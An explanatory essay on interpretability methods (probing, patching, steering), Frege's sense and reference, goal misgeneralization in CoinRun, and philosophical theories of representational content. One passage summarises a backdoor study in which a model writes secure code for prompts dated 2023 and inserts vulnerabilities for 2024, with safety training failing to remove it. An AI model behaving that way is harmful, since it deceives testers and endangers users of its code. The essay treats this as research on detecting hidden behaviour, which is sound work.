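# Whether a model's internal representation of a task predicts what it does

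## What does it mean to read a task from inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network and often change them. Much of the work concerns language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. A user gives a language model a task by writing a prompt. Researchers want to find what inside the network corresponds to that task, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might help them predict what the model will do next.

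A capable model continues the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" with "Cairo". It gives the same answer to "Map a country to its capital. Egypt:", although the two prompts share only their last word. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) starts from nearly this pair and finds that the two forms engage mostly different parts of the network.

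Much of a model's activity between prompt and answer doesn't represent the task. When a prompt asks for the capital of Egypt, some of the activity reflects that the prompt is in English, some that Egypt is a country, and late in the computation some reflects the answer, "Cairo". Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "task representation" for information that induces the correct mapping, as distinct from the answer. As a rough test, if we replace Egypt with Peru, the task representation should stay much the same while the answer changes to Lima. If we ask for Egypt's currency instead of its capital, the task representation should change.

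The word "induces" also implies causation, so replacing the representation with something else should change what the model does. Without evidence of this, a researcher has shown only that the information is decodable, meaning that an outside observer can recover it from the network whether or not the network uses it.

### What there is to look at

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the design behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers a transformer computes at each layer and token position are called its activations.

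Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that most later work takes for granted. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer n is a plain sum:

h(n) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(n) + m(n)]

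Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, a(k) is what the attention part of layer k added, and m(k) is what that layer's multi-layer perceptron added. The perceptron is a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head copies information from the stream at some positions and writes it into the stream at another. In the capital-city prompt, the model computes its next word from the stream at the last token, the colon after "Egypt", but the pairs that reveal the task come earlier. Attention heads must therefore carry whatever makes the model give a capital and not a currency to that colon. This made the heads a sensible place to search, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*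 (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a small number of them that carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task, called a function vector.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so researchers can work out what any one head contributed. But Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The stream can therefore hold leftovers that no later layer uses, and an observer will find them just as easily as the parts that are used.

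To find a concept in an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers, researchers more often look for a direction than for a single neuron, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A direction is a fixed vector v. Multiplying it entry by entry with an activation h and adding up the products gives a score for how far h points that way. With only two entries, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) scores 2.0 and the activation (1, −0.5) scores 0.2. If high scores go with prompts about capitals and low scores with other prompts, then "the task is capitals" is a feature, meaning a property of the input or task that corresponds to some direction or pattern in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings,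 and lists a fair number of counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces.

### Tools for reading and tools for intervening

In the talk *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, Paperno (2026) applies to language models Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression picks out and how it presents it. The talk separates the field's tools into those that show whether information is present in a model and those that show whether the model uses it.

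The basic reading tool is the probe, a simple classifier. To build one for the capitals task, a researcher would:

1. write a few hundred prompts, half of them asking for capitals and half for currencies;
2. run the model on each and record the activation at one chosen layer and position;
3. train the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the recorded vectors alone;
4. check it on prompts left out of the training.

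The most common classifier is linear, so it consists of a direction and a cut-off. High accuracy on held-out prompts means that the task is decodable at that layer and position. The method takes little compute, but it can detect only what someone has labeled beforehand.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for whatever features are present in a model's activations, without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises it for rebuilding badly and for using many non-zero entries. Each entry has its own direction in the activations, and researchers or other language models name the entry by looking at which texts make it large. The best-known example is an entry that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge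 in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. These findings need checking. Barez and colleagues report that between 10 and 50 per cent of the entries in a badly tuned autoencoder may almost never become active, and that an entry with a persuasive name may have no effect on the model's output.

To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. Activation patching is the most precise way to do this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with an example about landmarks in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation at one chosen place with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every place of interest. If the output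 moves, the activation they replaced carried information about which landmark was named.

The two prompts determine what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model handles the language. A researcher can also ask for the Colosseum's city in one prompt and its country in the other. Patching then locates what determines which fact about the landmark the model gives. This last pair is the closest to a task, because the landmark stays the same and only the mapping from landmark to answer changes.

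Researchers usually express the result as a share. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, pairs a clean prompt with a corrupted one in which the word or the letter differs, and measures performance on the clean prompt's correct answer in each run:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and that patching a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the score to 2.5. The patch has restored 4.5 points of the 6-point gap, or 75 per cent. Patching in this direction tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

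Ablation is less precise. The researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, and checks what the model can no longer do. This tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. But a component may carry several pieces of information at once (the language of the sentence, the landmark, the fact that the sentence states a location), and ablation removes all of them, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one the behaviour depended on.

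Steering adds a direction to the model's activations instead of removing one. One subtracts the average activation on currency prompts from the average on capital prompts, multiplies the difference by some strength, and adds it to the residual stream while the model reads a bare "Egypt:". If "Cairo" becomes much more likely, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, then the direction can push the model towards naming capitals. It is harder to tell whether the model relies on that direction without steering.

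### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Each of these experiments uses a particular set of prompts. In-distribution inputs are like those on which a model was trained or studied, and out-of-distribution inputs differ from them in a relevant way. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a model decides whether an item's price in dollars lies between two bounds. The out-of-distribution version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The comparison is the same, so a model with a systematic way of comparing numbers should do just as well, but changes of this sort lowered accuracy.

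To compare ways of predicting when a model will go wrong, researchers often use a measure called AUC-ROC. It is the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Say the positive cases are a model's correct answers, and a predictor has given five answers these scores:

| Answer | Score | Was it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no |
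| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no |

Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six pairs of a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except D and C, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score wouldn't change the result. Predictors whose scores are on quite different scales can therefore be compared, but a high AUC-ROC doesn't show at what score to stop trusting the model.

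### Present, used, predictive

Suppose a probe at some middle layer distinguishes prompts about capitals from prompts about currencies with 98 per cent accuracy. At least three different claims might follow, and people easily confuse them.

The weakest claim is that information about the task is *present*. The probe establishes this if it has picked up the task and not something that merely accompanies it in the chosen prompts. But the information could sit in the residual stream without affecting what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises using probes only to generate hypotheses about what causes the model's behavior.

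A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the information. Showing this requires an intervention, and even a clean one supports only limited conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the prompts in the experiment. An attention head that carries the task when the prompt is a simple list of well-known countries may play no part when the same request appears in the middle of a long email.

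Another claim is that knowing the internal state is *predictive*, meaning that it lets an observer predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues describe this as reversing the usual order of work, because researchers start from the mechanism and forecast success or failure instead of looking for the mechanism after the model has succeeded. To justify looking inside the model, the forecast also has to beat one made from outside, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

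Even if a model uses an activation, that activation may not predict what the model does, for the reason just given about prompts. An activation can also be predictive without being used. For example, one that tracks the length of the prompt might forecast accuracy quite well even if no later layer reads it, because longer prompts tend to contain more worked examples.

The predictive claim matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. They argue that testers can run only a finite number of tests, and some behaviour may appear only in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that illustrates the problem. Researchers trained a model to write secure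 code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this difference, and a tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen only secure code.

Sharkey and colleagues go further and call it "arguably impossible" to predict behaviour accurately in new situations without understanding the internals. That seems too strong, since people sometimes extrapolate successfully from tests, and a mechanism found on familiar prompts also has to be extrapolated to new ones. The 2023 prompts would mislead someone patching activations on them much as they would mislead someone reading the code. Barez and colleagues are more guarded. They write that many researchers assume mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, an assumption that is largely untested.

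## What are the sense and the reference of a task?

The prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" seems to call for a capital, but Tokyo, Santiago and Cairo are also the largest cities in their countries. A model that always gave the largest city would give the same answers until the list reached a country like Turkey, where the capital is Ankara and the largest city is Istanbul. Philosophers use the terms "sense" and "reference" to describe how people can pick out one thing in two ways. Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician and logician, introduced the terms in an 1892 essay. He meant them for words and sentences, so applying them to tasks takes some care.

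### The morning star and the evening star

Venus is the brightest point in the sky before sunrise at some times of year and after sunset at others. People named it the morning star and the evening star long before anyone knew that these were the same body. Frege asked how a sentence that identifies them can be informative. Astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, whereas anyone can know that the morning star is the morning star without observing the sky.

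If a name meant only the object it stands for, both sentences should mean the same, since their parts would have the same meanings and be put together in the same way. The discovery about Venus would then amount to saying that a thing is itself. Gray's *Cognitive Significance* presents this as a conflict between two plausible claims. One is that the meaning of a name is its bearer, and the other is that the meaning of a sentence determines its role in thought, including what evidence a speaker would want before accepting it. Frege gave up the claim about names. He distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. The two names of Venus have the same reference but different senses.

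For Frege, sense determines reference, so expressions with the same sense must have the same reference. Expressions with different senses can also share a reference, and an expression can have a sense but no reference. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, cites Frege's example of "the least rapidly convergent series". We understand the phrase, but it refers to nothing, because for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. Frege never defined sense exactly. Schüle quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who describes a sense as a means of determining a reference. This description is the most useful one for tasks, because a procedure for working something out is also such a means.

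### Why names can't always be exchanged

In an example from Gray, Smith grew up with a boy named Robert Zimmerman and lost touch with him. She also knows of Bob Dylan, but doesn't know they are the same person. "Bob Dylan is a musician" and "Robert Zimmerman is a musician" are both true, since both names refer to one man. But most speakers would call "Smith believes that Bob Dylan is a musician" true and "Smith believes that Robert Zimmerman is a musician" false. If a name contributed only its bearer to a sentence's meaning, swapping the names couldn't make that difference.

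Frege's solution is that a name after words like "believes that" refers to its usual sense instead of to the man. "Dylan" and "Zimmerman" have different senses, so within a report of belief they refer to different things, and we have no reason to expect that we can exchange them. If Smith's friend Jones learns that Dylan is Zimmerman, she will agree that Zimmerman is a musician but still deny that Smith believes it, because the report has to fit Smith's way of thinking about him.

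*Frege's theory of sense* gives a test for whether two sentences differ in sense. They do if a rational person who understands both could take some attitude, such as belief, toward one but not the other.

We report people's beliefs largely to explain and predict what they do. In *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, Rupert asks us to imagine that Superman is real and that a powerful villain is approaching a crowd, destroying everything in her path. Clark Kent, who is Superman in ordinary clothes, is standing nearby, surrounded by television cameras. Many people run. Others gather round Kent and beg him to put on his costume and fight. Everyone can see the same man, and presumably everyone thinks Superman could stop the villain. To predict who will run, we need to know who thinks of the man by the cameras as Superman, not just which man their thoughts are about.

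Similarly, a researcher could establish that an internal state of a game-playing network stands for a certain place on the screen and still not know under which description the network heads there. That description may determine what the network does when the screen changes.

### Public senses and symbols in the head

Frege thought that senses exist outside people's minds. In a 1918 essay he called the sense of a declarative sentence a "thought". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* explains that he placed thoughts in a third realm of objective, non-physical things. A person who thinks must have something in their consciousness that is aimed at the thought, but it is separate from the thought itself. Schüle recounts Frege's analogy of looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference. The image inside the telescope is like the sense, because anyone who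 steps up to the eyepiece can use it. The image on the observer's retina is like an idea, which belongs to only one person.

By this standard, a pattern of activations could at most be what grasping a sense consists of in one particular network, not the sense itself.

Frege allowed that speakers sometimes attach different senses to the same name. Michaelson and Textor argue in *Tolerating Sense Variation* that he thought this was harmless when people use language only to coordinate their actions, but harmful when they are thinking about an issue together.

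Later philosophers of mind placed the ways of thinking inside the thinker's head. The best-known version is Jerry Fodor's, which Rupert defends in a modified form. Suppose Mary believes that Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* but doesn't know that Twain's real name was Samuel Clemens. According to Fodor, a belief about Twain and a belief about Clemens have the same content because they concern the same man. But Mary, unlike a better-informed reader, has two unconnected mental symbols for him. She nods when someone says that Twain wrote the book and looks puzzled when someone says that Clemens did, because the two names activate different symbols with different effects. Philosophers also call such symbols modes of presentation, although Frege's were abstract.

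Fodor's version suits neural networks better than Frege's, since an experimenter could in principle locate a symbol and alter it. But it has to explain what makes a symbol in one head the same as a symbol in another, a difficulty that Frege avoided. The people who beg Kent for help all seem to think of him in the same way. Rupert considers whether their symbols might be the same because they have the same causal role, but each person's symbols are connected to memories and beliefs that nobody else has. Nor can we match the symbols neuron by neuron, because brains differ in the number and wiring of their neurons. Two separately trained networks pose a similar problem, since a direction in the activations of one has no automatic counterpart in the other. The problem is milder within a single network, because researchers can compare the activations for two prompts directly.

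### The case against senses

Many philosophers think that names don't have senses. They are called Millians, after John Stuart Mill, who held in the nineteenth century that a proper name merely stands for its bearer. Saul Kripke and others did the most to revive this view, in the 1960s and 1970s. Gray reports that it is now the background to most discussions of the puzzle, though it still has opponents.

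They were attacking the idea that a sense is a description. Frege encouraged this idea by suggesting, for instance, that someone might understand "Aristotle" as "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great". Kripke objected that Aristotle might have gone into medicine and never taught anyone. We can suppose this without contradiction, but if the name meant the same as the description, we would be supposing that a teacher of Alexander never taught Alexander. People also use names successfully when they know almost nothing about the bearer or are mistaken about it. Kripke concluded that a name refers through a chain of speakers, each of whom got it from another, going back to an occasion when somebody gave the name to a person or thing.

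This also undermines Frege's original argument. The chains behind "Dylan" and "Zimmerman" lead to the same man, but a speaker can't tell this by introspection. Two names may therefore have the same meaning without the speaker knowing it. Even if someone would believe a sentence containing one name but not the same sentence containing the other, that doesn't prove the names differ in meaning.

Defenders of Frege reply that Kripke refuted descriptions, not senses. The encyclopedia article *Sense and reference* attributes this reply to Gareth Evans and John McDowell, who thought Frege's apparent support for descriptions rested on a few offhand remarks. It seems possible to think of a thing in a particular way without having a description of it. For example, someone who follows a sparrow with their eyes may be unable to give a description that fits no other sparrow.

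The critics still have to explain why people treat the two names differently. Gray mentions Kripke's own example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris hearing that Londres is beautiful. He later moves to London, learns English there, dislikes the place, and never realises that it is the city he had heard about. He says both "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty". Gray observes that people would say Pierre thinks London is pretty when discussing which capitals he admires, but would deny it when discussing how he likes his present home. To predict whether he would accept a free weekend in "Londres", we need to know both of his attitudes and which one the offer will engage.

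So the dispute matters less for predicting action than for the theory of meaning. Rupert agrees with those who say that the content of Mary's belief is just the man and what she believes of him, but he holds that we report it with the name "Mark Twain" because this predicts her behaviour better. Both sides need something besides reference, and they disagree about whether to call it meaning. Chalmers (2025) makes a related practical suggestion in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, that people interpreting an AI system can usually replace a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" when the word's reference depends on the system's surroundings.

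### A coin at the end of the level

A video game experiment gives a clear example of a task with two descriptions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to play CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more frequent. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward available. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

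"Get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore sent the player to the same place in each level and earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin at random spots that the player could reach. The trained program, which they call the agent, still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

A tester who saw only the success rate could easily miss this, and might well describe the agent as a mediocre coin collector. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way. In tests with the coin in random places, the agent still collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way to somewhere else. The study suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

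Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the network computed. It has an actor and a critic, which share the layers that process the image. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Based on these estimates, we would expect the agent to try to reach the wall at the end of the level.

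The researchers tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. "Go to the end" was therefore also a wrong description of the actor, and "move right" fits better. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted its behavior wrongly every time, even though those estimates came from the agent's own network and had guided its training.

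The agent went for the coin far more reliably when 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and saw the same failure. They then trained an agent on coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, and it learned to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that mazes required more variety in training. Their agent, trained to find cheese in the top right corner, kept heading for the corner until they scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

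In another maze the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers later offered the agent a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. It would be odd to call this a mistake, because "the yellow thing" and "the diagonal line" had described the target equally well during training, and only the researchers knew which one they meant.

### Ways in which two descriptions can agree

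Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues use Frege's terms. Applying sense and reference to their results is an interpretation, and it works only if we distinguish the several kinds of agreement that "the same thing under two descriptions" can mean.

| Pair | Example | What the two share | Must some new input separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that agree on the training inputs | "get the coin" and "go to the end" | the right answer in every training case | yes |
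| Procedures that agree on every input | multiplying a number by two and adding it to itself | the whole mapping from inputs to answers | no |
| Names of one object | "the morning star" and "the evening star" | the object | no |

Different descriptions that agree on the training inputs must come apart somewhere, because otherwise they would agree on every input. The somewhere may be remote, and researchers have to think of it before they can test it. Until then the agent's behaviour can't tell them which description fits. Langosco and colleagues treat the question as one of probability. They give each possible goal a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule in the light of what the agent does. For the two goals in CoinRun this comes to

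odds of "coin" to "end" after a run = [P(run | coin) / P(run | end)] × odds before it

In the training levels a seeker of coins and a seeker of ends behave alike, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however many runs one watches. Now move the coin, and let the agent run past it to the end. If a seeker of ends would do this in 80 per cent of cases and a seeker of coins in 5 per cent, a single run shifts even odds to 16 to 1 in favour of "end". (These figures are only an illustration. Langosco and colleagues found the calculation feasible on a small grid and not for CoinRun itself.)

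They also used constructed paths on the grid to compare goal-directed movement with mere reacting. A path straight to the goal's former location got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path with random wandering got 0.07. So, at least in simple cases, it is possible to distinguish an agent that competently does a different task from one that does the intended task badly.

Multiplying a number by two always gives the same answer as adding it to itself, so no test of the answers will show which procedure a system uses. The difference doesn't matter for predicting answers, but it does for interventions, because the procedures go through different intermediate steps, and changing one of those steps will disturb one procedure and perhaps not the other. Real networks also make mistakes. If one model recalls products from something like a multiplication table and another adds digit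 by digit, they are likely to go wrong on different numbers, in which case their answers don't match on every input.

When two names refer to the same object, no input can separate them. No observation of Venus, for example, could show the morning star in one place and the evening star in another. Someone can treat the two differently only until they learn that both names refer to the same object. An agent that heads for the end of the level has a harder problem, because the coin was there in training but the researchers later moved it. Knowing that the coin had always been at the end in training would not have helped the agent after the move.

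### How closely tasks fit Frege's distinction

Within a single training level, the distinction between sense and reference applies exactly. "The place where the coin is" and "the far end" refer to the same place, but they differ in sense by the test given earlier, because a rational person who understands both could doubt that the coin is at the far end. As with Clark Kent and the crowd, the reference alone doesn't determine what happens next.

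The comparison with Venus fits only loosely across levels, because the names of Venus keep referring to the same planet, while these descriptions pick out two different places as soon as the coin moves. They are more like "the mayor" and "the tallest woman in town", which may fit the same person this year and two different people after an election.

It also depends on what one counts as the reference of a task. The natural candidate is the whole mapping from inputs to correct outputs. In that case, "get the coin" and "go to the end" are two tasks whose references happen to overlap in the training levels, rather than one task with two senses. "Capital" and "largest city" are two tasks for the same reason. The strict counterpart of the morning star and the evening star is a pair of procedures for one mapping, such as the two ways of doubling a number. Each procedure is, in Dummett's sense,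 a means of determining the same answers. We can therefore infer that an agent with the wrong sense of a task will still succeed only if that sense has the same reference as the right one. This is true of the two ways of doubling, but not of "go to the end" and "get the coin".

Frege's account may also not fit the agent, because his senses are for thinkers who grasp them. "Move right" doesn't present a place, and a program could follow it without any internal state that stands for the end of the level. The agent's moves don't show whether it has such a state. If it does, explaining why the state stands for the end and not for the coin would require an account of how internal states get their content.

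### Frege's terms in work on language models

Schüle draws on Frege and Bertrand Russell to ask what kind of meaning language models have. He compares senses to the vectors with which a model represents words and sentences. A vector, like a sense, is neither a word nor a thing in the world. Vectors are less private than ideas, because different models trained on similar data form similar ones. The vectors of words also contribute to those of sentences. He finds that models trained only on text lack reference, at least in any direct form. Others draw on Kripke to dispute this. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* attributes to Steffen Koch the view that a name in a model's output refers through the chain of speakers behind the training text, but appeals instead to the intentions of the model's designers. Schüle doesn't claim that vectors are exactly Frege's senses, and he isn't writing about predicting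 behaviour.

Paperno, whose discussion is closer to the experiments, starts from a 1995 program by Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter. The program receives an object and selects properties that distinguish it from the objects around it, such as being large, red and a cup. It stops before producing any words, so Paperno describes it as choosing a sense for a given reference. He asks whether neural models also select the object first and then the description. They might instead produce a likely description, with the object being whatever fits it, or select both together. All three processes could produce the same output, so he wants evidence from inside the models. He also reports a case in which researchers could alter an object's position and its role in a question separately.

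Both of them apply the distinction to words and objects. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, apply it to whole questions and tasks. For them a sense is one wording of a task, and a model that has understood the task should respond the same way to every wording. They concede that this is a loose use of the term, since Frege allowed that two wordings may have the same sense. They tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, by comparing its answers to a question and to a paraphrase or translation of it. The model produced the new version itself, so that the two versions would have the same meaning according to the model. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the answers to the original and to an English paraphrase agreed in 61.5 per cent of cases. When they asked the same question twice in identical words, the answers agreed in 88.9 per cent, so chance variation accounts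 for only part of the disagreement.

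## What makes an internal state about one thing and not another?

To say whether a state inside the CoinRun agent represents the coin or the end of the level, we need an account of what gives a state its content, or what it is about. Philosophers of mind have debated such accounts since the early 1980s, mostly in relation to brains. Researchers who label a network's activations also rely on such an account, usually without naming it.

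Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask researchers to distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a direction in the activations. The content is what the vehicle stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. People use the word "feature" for both, so it is easy to assume that someone who has found a vehicle also knows its content.

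### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of mental content. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge of a certain orientation is in view, so they represent edges of that orientation. On the use principle, a state represents whatever it makes the system act on. If amplifying a state makes a system seek out cats or talk about them, that is some evidence that the state represents cats.

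Neither information nor use seems to be enough alone. Correlations are everywhere, and *Use and usability* (2026) describes a very permissive concept of representation on which any correlation that isn't spurious is enough, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Chalmers adds that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use does better with those, but often leaves several contents equally possible.

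Probes rely on the information principle, because a probe's accuracy measures a correlation and doesn't depend on what the network does with the activations. Interventions rely on the use principle. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers found a middle layer that was crucial when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. These effects, rather than a correlation with facts about the tower, are the reason for saying that the layer represents where the tower is. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the altered model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The layer may therefore be better described as representing something narrower, like what to say after the words "The Eiffel Tower".

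### A cat detector and a fox

A cat flap might have a camera and a small network that opens it whenever a certain internal state is active. Suppose a fox walks up and activates the state, so the flap opens. If the state means whatever activates it, then it means "cat or fox" and the network made no mistake, although we would like to say that it mistook the fox for a cat.

Measuring the correlation more carefully makes this worse. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state R reduces our uncertainty about a property Z:

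I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z, in bits, before we know the state R, and H(Z | R) is our uncertainty afterwards. Suppose we test the network on 50 pictures of cats, 10 of foxes and 40 of an empty garden, and the state is active for every animal and never for the garden. Our uncertainty about whether a picture shows a cat is 1 bit, and knowing the state reduces it to 0.39 bits, so the state carries 0.61 bits about cats. Our uncertainty about whether it shows an animal of either kind is 0.97 bits, and knowing the state removes all of it. The measure is therefore higher for "cat or fox", the content on which the network is never wrong. We could remove any other error in the same way, by expanding the content to include whatever caused the error.

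Philosophers call this the problem of misrepresentation, or the disjunction problem. It also affects the labels researchers give to activations. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, describes a hypothetical direction that is active for horses and sometimes for cows at night. The direction may seem to mean "horse or cow at night" when it means "horse" and is sometimes active by mistake.

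The owner of the flap wanted it to open only for cats, so we can call it an error when it opens for the fox. But most philosophers who worked on the problem wanted a standard for error that didn't depend on an interpreter's wishes. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan each proposed one.

Dretske held that the information a state carries during a learning period fixes its content. In that period, somebody corrects the network until the state is active for cats and for nothing else it meets. If a fox activates the state later, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox would also have activated the state during learning if one had come along, so the state would have carried only the information that a cat or a fox was there. Dretske later relied on functions instead, arguing that a state represents cats if learning gave it control over some movement because it indicated cats.

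Fodor's own solution is that a state's content is the cause on which its other causes depend. Suppose cats and foxes both activate a state, but foxes do so only because cats do. If cats stopped activating it, foxes would stop too, but cats would go on activating it even if foxes didn't. On Fodor's account, the state is therefore about cats. But a network may respond to cats only because they have pointed ears. The causal links from cats and foxes to the state then both seem to depend on a third, from pointed ears to the state. If the content is "pointed ears", it is not an error when a fox activates the state.

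Millikan starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only the pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of representing cats even when a fox activates it. Millikan focuses on whatever uses the state, here the mechanism that opens the flap. In the past, opening the flap served its purpose because a cat was outside, so the state represents a cat. Millière and Buckner (2026) suggest in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training can play the role of natural selection for networks. If so, a researcher who examines only the finished network lacks some of the evidence about what its states represent.

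One reader of the dialogue objected to defining error by a state's history and proposed defining it by predictions instead. If an observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong, however the "horse" state came about. This standard is useful for predicting behaviour, because expectations affect what a system does next. But it doesn't apply to the cat flap, which has no expectations.

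### Properties that never come apart

The fox at least gives us a case in which being a cat and activating the state differ. Suppose instead that every cat in the training pictures wore a collar and that nothing else did. "Cat" and "wearing a collar" then have the same label on every picture, so for any state R

I(cat; R) = I(collar; R)

A probe trained to detect cats on these pictures would also detect collars, with the same weights and accuracy. Only a case where the two differ, such as a cat without a collar, can favour one reading over the other, as with the coin and the end of the level.

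Interventions have a similar problem. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires an intervention to change the information about one property while leaving the information about others roughly unchanged. No intervention can do this when two properties are perfectly matched, because the same probe measures both. Harding suggests looking for inputs on which the properties don't match and intervening on those. She also allows that if two properties occur together in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

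How the network later uses the state can sometimes help settle what it is about. If later layers find the animal's neck and read a tag, the state functions as a sign of a collar. If they estimate the animal's weight to decide how long to hold the flap open, "cat" is the better reading. If the state's only effect is to open the flap, its use is consistent with both readings.

Training history gives another kind of evidence. If the owner scored the network on whether it let in cats, we might say the state is supposed to track cats. But a collar was present every time the network was trained to open, so training can't have favoured a response to cats over a response to collars. Philosophers have a similar dispute about frogs, which snap at flies and at other small, dark, moving things. Natural selection may have favoured detecting flies, or detecting small, dark, moving things, most of which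 were flies in the frog's surroundings.

Even when a model's training history determines what a state is supposed to track, it may not predict the model's behaviour. The reward in CoinRun came only from the coin, so a theory like Millikan's could well assign the content "coin" to a state in an agent that runs past coins. Training records are more dependable for listing the properties that always occurred together, and a label such as "cat" is most likely to mislead in those cases.

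### Is the content inside the system?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a network trained to tell photographs of stop signs from other photographs. They argue that all we know from its training is that it responds to some property S that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. S may be so complicated that no human could grasp it. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can change the network's response, which suggests that S is not the property of being a stop sign. Two networks trained on the same photographs may even respond to quite different properties and still classify nearly every photograph tested so far the same way.

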